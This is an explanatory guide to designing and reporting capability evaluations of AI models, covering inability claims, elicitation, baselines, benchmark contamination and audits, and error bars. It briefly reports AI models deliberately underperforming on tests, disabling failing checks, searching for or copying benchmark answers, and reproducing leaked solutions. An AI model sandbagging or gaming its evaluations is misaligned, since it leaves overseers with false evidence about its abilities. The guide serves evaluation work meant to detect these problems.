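# Designing, pre-registering and reporting capability evaluations of AI models

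## What a capability evaluation is and why its result depends on how it is run

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. The model is a trained neural network, now usually a large language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Companies that build the most advanced models, government institutes, independent research groups and academics all run these tests. The results help decide whether to release a model, which safeguards it needs and whether a regulator should intervene.

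The simplest form of capability evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology. Much of what worries governments about AI does not resemble an exam question, so evaluators also set agent tasks, in which the model works inside a computer environment. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of resources. A language model only produces text, so to do this it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Evaluators also set an inference budget, which limits the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time, money or attempts the model may use on a task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common agent task in computer security, the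 agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and software can check whether it did. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's use of these exercises. The report predates the institute's renaming in February 2025 and is now partly out of date.

The word "evaluation" has both a narrow and a wide sense. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses it to mean a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark. The funder Coefficient Giving uses it for the whole process of measuring performance, including the test conditions, grading and reporting. Beth Barnes, co-founder of the evaluation group METR, made a similar distinction in a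 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas her group had in mind a protocol, which includes removing failures unrelated to ability before the actual measurement starts. The wide sense is more useful because two teams can run the same data set and get different results.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but decline nearly every time a user asks for one. The Network's guide treats propensity evaluations as a separate field. Scores can confuse the two, because a refusal and a genuine failure both score zero. Telling them apart requires reading the transcript, which is the full record of the model's outputs and actions in one run.

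A test's result also depends on elicitation, the work evaluators do after training to bring out what the model can do. This can include rewording the prompt, adding tools, improving the scaffold, allowing repeated attempts or fine-tuning (a further, narrower round of training). The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation measured and the higher score that more or better elicitation would have reached. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. That seems right, but it doesn't mean evaluators should always push for the maximum. A team asking whether a chatbot would help an inexperienced criminal should prompt it the way such a person would, and AISI suggested taking the prompts from recorded interactions with inexperienced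 users. A team worried about a well-funded group should assume that someone competent will build the scaffold.

The way an evaluation is run matters especially because developers' safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability that a developer fixes in advance and that trigger a decision or a safeguard. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a typical example: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators have to turn that threshold into tasks, run them, and judge whether the model has reached it. How much evidence they need depends on the kind of claim they want to make.

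### Existence, rate and inability claims

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team wants to know whether a model can break into a computer. It sets up a practice server with a known weakness, hides a password on it, gives the model a command line and a budget of 200,000 tokens, and runs the task ten times. In one run, the model finds the password. In five, it follows a wrong idea until the tokens run out. In one, it has found the weakness and is halfway through exploiting it when the tokens run out. In two, it declines to attack a computer. In the last, the command line crashes at the first step.

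An existence claim is the claim that the model can do the task at all. One success is enough to establish it, even with nine failures. The team only has to read the successful transcript and confirm that the model really broke in. The finding is permanent but narrow: it covers only this model, scaffold, budget and server.

A rate claim is that the model succeeds with a given frequency, so failures count too. One success in ten runs gives an estimate of 10 per cent, but with so few runs the exact 95 per cent confidence interval stretches from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The team should exclude the crash from the denominator, because it is no evidence about the model. The refusals should stay in if the claim concerns the product as the public will get it, and come out if it concerns the underlying ability, which leaves one success in seven. To claim a rate for "servers of this kind", the team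 needs to test a sample of servers, however many times it reruns this one. The Network's guide warns that the method of combining attempts affects what an evaluation measures, so the scoring rule can also change which claim the result supports. If a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the model in the example scores 100 per cent on it, compared with 10 per cent when the score is the average over attempts.

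An inability claim is the claim that the model cannot do the task. As things stand, the one success refutes it. But suppose somebody rereads that transcript and finds that the model never broke in, and instead opened a readable file where the engineer who built the server had left the password. The score would then be zero out of ten and the existence claim would lose its only support, but the ten transcripts still would not show that the model cannot do the task. Four of the runs (the crash, the two refusals and the one with the password file) never tested the ability. In one of the six that did, the model was on course when its budget ran out. A model that truly succeeds one time in ten would also fail six times in a row with a probability of about 53 per cent.

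More runs would address the uncertainty due to chance, but repeating the same set-up does not show what the model could do under conditions the team did not try, such as a larger budget, a version of the model without refusals, a scaffold that keeps notes, or fine-tuning on similar servers. A claim that the model is unable to do a task therefore has to rest on an argument about those untried conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says that such a claim is only as good as the effort made to elicit the capability, and that it is well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

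Failed attempts to draw out a capability are still some evidence that a model lacks it. Barnes said in the AXRP interview that she had no systematic way to be confident that an untried method would not work really well, but she also thought that the longer people try to make a model useful without large gains, the less likely a hidden leap becomes. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release, it forecast how far the public would later get beyond its own results, and the public's results fell at the low end of that forecast. An inability claim is therefore defensible as a dated judgement about a given effort and a given adversary. The date matters because, as Frontier Model Forum points out, a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with later tools.

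To call a model "below the threshold" is to claim that it cannot do something, which is the kind of claim that tests support least well. This is a problem for safety policy because a developer relies on that claim when it uses test results to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is easier in principle, but it takes more than one success on one server. Coefficient Giving asks for evaluations that can "rule in" serious risks, meaning that strong performance would be compelling evidence that a model can cause serious harm. It expects these evaluations to need harder and more relevant tasks than most existing benchmarks contain.

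### Underestimating and overestimating

An evaluation can underestimate a model's ability, often for mundane reasons. Barnes gave AXRP the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but is impossible from a data centre, because another system detects the model as a bot. This is a spurious failure, meaning that its cause is easily fixed and doesn't reflect a limit of the model. The Network's guide lists other causes, including misread instructions, formatting errors, refusals, and providers that serve a degraded copy of the model through compression or a faulty configuration. Bad luck and bad strategy can also lower scores, as they do for people. METR once gave a task to a research engineer from Anthropic, who spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work and ended with no score.

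A low score can also result from deliberate underperformance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites 2025 work by van der Weij and colleagues on fine-tuning a model to approximately match the capability profile of a weaker one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for more testing, since the set-up may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

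An evaluation can also overestimate a model's ability. The test questions, or similar ones, may have been in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The model may also find a way round the task, like the one with the stray password file. The Network's guide mentions models that search for benchmark answers online and models that disable the failing checks in a programming exercise. Tuning prompts and scaffold helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model, but if they tune on the tasks they will report, some of the gain will be specific to those tasks. AISI therefore used separate tasks for elicitation and testing.

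Underestimating and overestimating a dangerous ability harm different people. When evaluators miss the ability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards that a correct result would have triggered, and third parties bear the harm. When evaluators overstate it, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards or delays the release, legitimate users lose access, and people take the next warning less seriously. Overestimating can also create safety risks. Frontier Model Forum describes relative assessments, in which a developer clears a new model by showing that it performs worse than an older one already judged safe. An inflated score for the older model then makes the new one seem less dangerous than it is.

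### Who evaluates, and when

Much of the testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that build them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). These companies also use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, which reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it.

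Ideas about when to test a model have changed. A single check before launch comes late if a model can already do damage inside the company, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes evaluating its models and their safeguards at three stages (research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Testing also continues after release, because a new tool, a longer context window or a better third-party scaffold can let users get more out of an unchanged model. AISI listed all three as occasions to test again.

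The best-known government testers are the UK's AISI and a US center within NIST. The US center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name ExecutiveGov uses in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) says the center evaluates software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, as well as cyber, chemical and biological capabilities relevant to national security. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements, so developers can withhold them. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and later in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold newer models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to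 ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October AISI was again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research have run pilots with developers, but many outside evaluators have only the interface available to any paying customer, or a short period of early access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that pre-release access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) finds that external evaluators often have too little access to the model, too little information about it and too little time to evaluate it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois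 law, SB 315, both refer to third-party evaluation, but these new rules have not yet closed the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most third-party evaluations have given outsiders no access to a developer's live internal systems.

A few weeks is not long by the evaluators' own estimates. The Frontier Model Forum estimated that mostly automated comparisons take days, and that closer assessments of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. AISI had earlier planned three tiers of testing, each to follow if the one before raised concerns: automated tests, taking one to two weeks including checking and reporting; tests with manual elicitation, taking another one to two weeks; and full probing by domain experts, taking several weeks. Running all three in sequence could easily take more than a month.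 A rushed team can still happen to find a success and establish an existence claim. Rushing weakens an inability claim most, because the claim's strength depends on the effort spent, and a short schedule leaves fewer hours for that effort. AISI designed and approved its experiments and even drafted the report before the model arrived (a form of pre-registration), so that it could spend its days with the model on elicitation and testing.

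## From the decision to be made to a testable claim and a set of tasks

An evaluator who designs a test before the model arrives has to begin with the decision that the result will inform. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the sequence that developers' safety plans followed at the time. The developer works out how the system could cause harm, designs proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the harmful act), and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding it. In 2024, AISI put a capability threshold between the harm and the tasks, and wanted to settle in advance which results would count as crossing it. The Frontier Model Forum described much the same sequence in 2025. Any of these steps can go wrong without any sign in the final score, and the steps are easier to see in a harmless example.

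### A worked example: maintaining a software library

Suppose a charity owns an open-source library that other programs use to read calendar files, and the two volunteers who maintain it want to retire. The charity could hand all the work to an AI agent, let the agent work but have a person approve each new version, or look for new volunteers. It should write these options down before testing the agent, because the test is only useful if different results would lead it to choose different options.

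The next step is to model how benefit and harm would arise. Bug reports now wait for months, and an agent might deal with them in hours. But thousands of programs install new versions of the library automatically, so a careless change to its handling of time zones would break them all at once. A stranger could also submit a helpful-looking improvement with a hidden back door, and the agent could accept it. A test of whether the agent can fix bugs would miss both problems.

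The charity's claim to test is now that, given the code, the queue of reports, a command line and $20 per report, the agent resolves at least 80 per cent of reports to libraries of this kind in a way that an experienced maintainer would accept, and accepts no more than one in a hundred malicious contributions. Both parts are rate claims, but the one about malicious contributions needs many more trials because it concerns a rare event.

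To measure "maintaining", the team has to break it into things it can observe: whether the agent reproduces a fault from a vague report, repairs it without changing behaviour that users rely on, spots a back door, and turns down requests that don't belong in the library. The team can't let an untested agent publish to real users, so it copies the library into a sealed environment. It writes sixty new bug reports and 300 malicious contributions, mixes the malicious contributions with honest ones, and adds a few simulated months in which reports and contributions arrive one after another. Testing the agent on single reports takes few resources, but the team needs a simulated month to see whether a hasty repair in the first week causes trouble in the fourth.

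Experienced maintainers of similar libraries then work through the same bug reports with the same information. If a panel would accept only 75 per cent of their work, a bar of 80 per cent holds the agent to a higher standard than the people it would replace. The charity can still move the bar now, but not after it has seen the agent's results. It might decide to hand over fully if the agent comes within five points of the human acceptance rate and rejects all 300 malicious contributions (which would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent). If the agent matches the maintainers on bugs but lets a back door through, a person would approve each version. Otherwise the charity would look for volunteers. People will argue most about the middle outcome, so that is the most useful one to decide on beforehand.

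### Whether the tasks measure the ability

"Maintaining a library" is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability the evaluator says it measures. The paper describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores from different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the charity's scores correlated as strongly with general-knowledge quizzes as with other tests of maintenance, they would mostly reflect general ability. Discriminant validity is probably the harder of the two to show for AI models,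 because so many scores rise together as models improve.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences, warns that tasks weakly linked to the ability they stand for lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected policy. Hard, carefully written problems can have this weakness too. Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, for the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, so that software can grade it. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests restricted to such answers usually require different skills from other mathematics. If so, a high score is good evidence that a model can find answers but weaker evidence that it can, for example,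 write proofs.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper first posted in September 2025, make a more general argument. They say that a score is always an inference, since it only counts as evidence of an ability once somebody has assumed what having that ability means. Most evaluators simply average the correct answers, and this already assumes a theory, known as classical test theory. It says that an observed score φ is a true score θ plus random error ε:

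φ = θ + ε

Averaging treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory models ability as a hidden quantity θ and gives each question a difficulty b and a weight a. The chance of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if the questions are bugs to fix and each has a weight of 1, an agent of ability 1 would fix a bug of difficulty 0 about 73 per cent of the time and a bug of difficulty 2 about 27 per cent of the time. Two agents that each fix half the bugs can get different ability estimates if the bugs they fix have different weights.

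Three more of the paper's theories come from the testing of people. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills. Each question requires some combination of these skills, and the models allow for careless slips and lucky guesses. Bayesian network models also let some skills depend on others. Response-time models also use how long a person takes to answer. For AI systems, Jo and Wilson suggest measuring computation instead, because delays mostly reflect hardware and networks.

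The choice of theory can change the charity's decision. Suppose a repair is acceptable only if the agent gets all five steps right. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, averages 90 per cent over the steps but completes only 59 per cent of the repairs.

Another problem with borrowing theories from human testing is that they treat mistakes as random noise that cancels out over many questions. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's errors shift systematically with the wording, the settings and the context, so they don't cancel out in a benchmark that asks each question in only one wording. To see how much the choice of theory matters, they analysed seven open models on eight tasks under four of the theories, using several wordings of each question. Averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. The two skill-based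 analyses also agreed with each other on most skills, but the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when the researchers added a separate skill for world knowledge, because poor film recommendations then counted partly against world knowledge. The choice of theory therefore matters much less for ranking models than for claiming that a model lacks a particular skill, since the skill estimates depended on a diagram of skills that the researchers had drawn themselves.

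Jo and Wilson consider two objections: that developers use benchmarks as quick engineering tools and can tolerate some ambiguity, and that predicting performance in real use matters more than interpreting the score. They accept that both purposes are legitimate, but reply that people go on to reuse the same scores in claims about progress or safety, where unstated assumptions mislead readers. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators write what a higher score means, whether the tasks draw on distinct skills, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory. The charity could fill one in on a single page, and I favour making this a habit because it takes so little effort.

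### Which assumptions a developer should declare

When a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, every link in the chain has to hold. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers list their assumptions and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the result. For a model that already exists, they name three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
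- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The elicitation was adequate.

They think developers may be able to justify all three for misuse by people, given enough expertise and better access to the model than the public gets. For an AI system acting harmfully on its own, they see no clear way to justify the proxy tasks or the elicitation. Covering every route to harm is also much harder in that case, because the system may find routes that no human thought of.

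Forecasts about future models need more assumptions, because evaluators have to watch for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one. The same three return in a harder form, and Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet show full coverage of future routes to harm, even for misuse. They add four others:

- The dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursor. They say nobody can rigorously justify this at present.
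- Enough training computation separates the two abilities for evaluators to notice the precursor in time. They say nobody can justify this either, since the abilities might arrive together.
- Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable. This may be feasible if developers report honestly.
- The forecasts are accurate. A good track record could support this, but none existed when they wrote.

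They would halt development where a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Even someone who rejects halting development can use the list to see what a reassuring test result does not prove.

The assumption about proxy tasks also depends on whether the claim is that the model can or can't do the real task. To support a claim of inability, the proxy has to be something the real task requires. To support a claim of ability, it has to be at least as demanding as the real task. For example, an agent that can't reproduce a bug from a clear report is unfit to maintain the library, but an agent that can reproduce it may still be unfit.

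### Choosing a format

Question sets are the quickest way to test a wide range of topics. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe AISI's early practice of asking hundreds of open-ended questions with answers of 100 to 400 words. They preferred these to multiple choice because a model can reach the right option by eliminating the wrong ones. They also found that question writers tended to drift from questions a real user would ask towards exam questions. A question set can show that a model knows how to release a new version of a library safely, but not that it would do so when working with a real code base.

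Agent tasks directly test whether a model can do the work, and software can often check the result. Their main limit is that the environment is artificial. A sealed copy of a library, for example, has no impatient users and no surprises that the team didn't put there. AISI regarded the choice between narrow tasks and larger, more realistic ones as an open question.

In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists interact with the model and can follow up odd behaviour, which a fixed test doesn't allow. AISI had them either work through the steps of a set scenario or pursue a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far the model got. But AISI usually tested each scenario only once, which can show that a behaviour occurs but gives almost no information about how often. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, add that these exercises tend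 to end as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could act on it or could have found it through a web search.

Human uplift studies fill that gap by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. They give the most direct evidence about misuse, but they can take months and provide little evidence about what an agent would do with no person involved. In open-world evaluations, a model attempts a few long, real tasks. These can reveal abilities and failures that nobody planned for, but they include too few cases to estimate reliably how often either occurs. The charity could try one by giving the agent a real but abandoned library for a month, under supervision.

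The format also depends on how much of the harmful process a team wants to reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck assessments, which test one ability, such as laboratory skill, that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm. In a threat simulation, people carry out a substantial part of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model. Testing a bottleneck takes fewer resources, but the result is reassuring only if the experts have picked the right one.

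AISI's three planned tiers of testing combined these formats. The first, or light, tier used automated tests, which AISI acknowledged had low accuracy and might not show the model's full capability. The second included manual elicitation, new attack strategies, close study of particular successes and failures, and some expert probing. The third could include an uplift study. The design's main weakness is that a model the light tier wrongly clears gets no further testing, and AISI did not know how often that would happen. One remedy is to set the light tier's threshold for further testing well below the level of real concern and accept the false alarms.

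### Baselines and control conditions

If the agent resolves 70 per cent of the bug reports, the charity still needs to know what the alternatives would achieve. For uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Suppose maintainers alone resolve 40 of 100 reports, the agent alone resolves 70, and maintainers with the agent resolve 72. The uplift ratio, which is people's performance with the AI divided by their performance without it, is 1.8. Without the AI-alone condition, the charity could not tell that the maintainers add only two resolved reports to what the agent achieves alone.

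The ratio can mislead in other ways. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 18 to 90 per cent both give a ratio of 5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. In a small study, though, zero successes may be due to chance. Reporting both success rates next to the ratio mostly addresses these problems.

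Vaccaro and colleagues also propose checking proxy tasks by measuring how similar tasks are to one another and testing whether scores on the proxy predict scores on other tasks within a set range of similarity. Their example of a passing result is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. That seems a low bar for a decision about safety, since the proxy could leave almost three quarters of the variation in the other scores unexplained.

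A human baseline requires decisions about who takes part, how long they get, and whether they can use the internet. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise agreeing on the comparison group with the people who will use the results, so that everyone knows beforehand whether a model beating that group would be a cause for concern. How participants are paid also matters, because a baseline from people who aren't trying would make the model look better than it is. AISI found that a flat fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones led some people to type a short wrong answer to a hard question and move on. For large studies, its staff asked colleagues to look for ways to earn the money without doing the work.

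Comparisons between models need controls too. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave every model the same plain command-line scaffold. This stops differences between developers' own software from affecting the comparison, but it may underrate a model that works best with other tools.

### Partial credit and grading

Scoring each task as pass or fail is simple, but evaluators can't tell from a run of zeros how close a model came. AISI suggested giving points for incomplete solutions or dividing hard tasks into milestones, so that evaluators get some warning before a model crosses a threshold. But partial credit can overstate a model's ability. Users of the calendar library gain nothing if an agent finds the fault but publishes a broken repair. The team should therefore report milestones to show how close the model came, and base the main claim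 on completed tasks.

Long answers and complicated repairs are expensive for experts to grade, so evaluators often use another language model as the grader. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen gave theirs the question and a written marking guide, and asked it to reason step by step before choosing "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "no answer". They measured its agreement with human experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On finished question sets, alpha was typically between 0.75 and 0.90.

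A grader can agree with the experts quite well overall and still mark one group of answers unfairly. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore also compared the share of answers that the experts and the grader marked correct, separately for humans and for each AI system. They hadn't found graders favouring their own output, though that result comes from early models. Better prompts improved the grader most, and taking the most common grade from five attempts helped less. They also warned that a grader that handles a weak model's answers well may fail on a stronger model's, because a stronger model can produce wrong answers that are harder to recognise. For a new system, they therefore typically had experts grade 50 of its answers in each question set, though the scale of this checking may have changed since.

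### Contamination

Models have probably seen many of the real bug reports from popular libraries, along with the repairs, so these reports are less suitable as test material for the charity than they look. Each task in SWE-bench, the well-known benchmark closest to the charity's problem, comes from a resolved problem report in a public Python project, so a model could have seen both the report and the repair in training. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check the change it makes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that experts selected for quality.

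OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns per task to draw out details that the model could only have learned in training. All three reproduced parts of the original repairs or the exact wording of reports for some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores.

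Holding back some problems gives a rough check on whether a developer's access to a benchmark gives its model an unfair advantage. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in its hardest tier, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that were held back. That is 25 per cent of the held-back problems and about 11 per cent of the rest, so there is no sign of an unfair advantage, although eight solved problems is a very small sample.

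Answers can also leak through the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. The charity's team should strip later versions from its copy of the library and write its own bug reports. A more thorough solution, used in mathematics, is to ask questions that nobody has answered. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that were open as of August 2026. They required proofs that a computer can verify and gave each model a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent. Such problems have no published answers to leak and don't depend on a marking guide that could be wrong, but few fields offer them.

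### Checking the tasks before use

Audits in 2026 found broken tasks in three prominent benchmarks. The rates are easy to misquote because each audit examined a different selection of tasks.

| Benchmark | What the audit examined | Faulty tasks found | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | At least 16.4% |
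| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public tasks, those that an automated filter flagged | 200 in a review by AI agents and a researcher; 249 in a review by engineers | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 135 corrected and 12 removed | 42% |

In OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI found that 35.5 per cent had tests that required unnecessary details. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the model had no way to determine. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for features missing from the task description, and another 5.1 per cent had other faults. Three experts had checked every task before the benchmark was released, which suggests that careful reading alone misses many faults.

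The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a model had trouble with. The 16.4 per cent in the table is a minimum, because it assumes that the other 362 tasks are sound. If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only slightly above the record of 80.9 per cent at the time, and any higher score would need explaining. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

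OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but five months later it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Models can still pass some of these broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 per cent, so if only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair could pass. The engineers picked this fault as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the AI agents in only 4.1 per cent. Faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, which is a reason to want an independent audit.

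In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an initial AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, before human review. The corrected version followed in June, with changes to 42 per cent of the problems. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's copy of Epoch's posts. This is fairly reassuring for people who compare models, but less so for anyone relying on a fixed threshold, which a model could miss because of errors in the test.

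The charity's team can catch many such faults with little effort. It can run the hidden tests on a known good repair, which should pass, and on the unchanged code, which should fail. It can also ask several engineers to solve each task using only the information that the agent will get, then check that the tests accept all their correct solutions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen put their questions through two or three rounds of answering and revision, and treated difficulty in grading as a sign that the marking guide needed work. When the team audits results from a trial run, it should include tasks that the agent passed, because checking only the failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too easy to pass.

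## How many tasks and runs are needed, and how to compute the result

Suppose the charity's agent makes acceptable repairs for 42 of the 60 bug reports, a success rate of 70 per cent. The bar was 80 per cent, but another 60 reports of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different score. The standard error (SE) measures how much the score would typically vary from one such set of tasks to the next. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with a success rate p over n tasks, the formula is

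SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the charity, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/60), or 5.9 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 58 to 82 per cent. If the team repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it computed this way should contain the true rate. The 80 per cent bar lies inside the interval, so the result does not establish whether the agent meets it. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. At this success rate, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 81 tasks, and a margin of 5 points takes about 323.

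The formula comes from ordinary statistics, which Miller (2024) adapted to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. This assumption doesn't suit every claim an evaluator might want to make. A NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The charity needs generalized accuracy because the agent will handle reports that haven't been written yet.

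Intervals for either kind of accuracy reflect only random variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, not the systematic errors that Jo and Wilson describe.

### More tasks or more runs per task

A score varies partly because some tasks are harder than others, so it depends on which tasks the team happened to choose. It also varies because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. With n tasks and K runs of each, Miller's formulas give

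SE = √((V + W/K)/n)

where V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the part that comes from W, while more tasks reduce both parts. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. For a budget of 240 runs, this implies:

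| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 60 | 4 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 12 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 24 | 9.5 points |

An evaluator who treats all 240 runs as independent results will report a standard error of 3.2 points whichever row applies. For a claim about these tasks only, the standard error does not include V and is about 2.6 points in every row. The team should decide whether it wants an accurate estimate for these tasks only or for the wider set they represent before it divides up the budget.

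How much repeated runs help depends on the tasks. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four models ten times on each task in GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. On most tasks, a model either passed or failed every time. W is then close to zero, and the evaluator learns almost nothing about other tasks by running the same ones again. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about tables, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. On logic puzzles, they varied more between runs and less between questions, so extra runs would help more there. A small pilot with several runs per task lets a team estimate V and W before it commits the rest of its budget.

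Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, to remove the variation between runs. On a true-or-false test, for example, the chance of a right answer might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, and V, the variance between questions in expected score, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run at the normal temperature is also 1/4, so the change doesn't reduce the total, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by repeating the questions.

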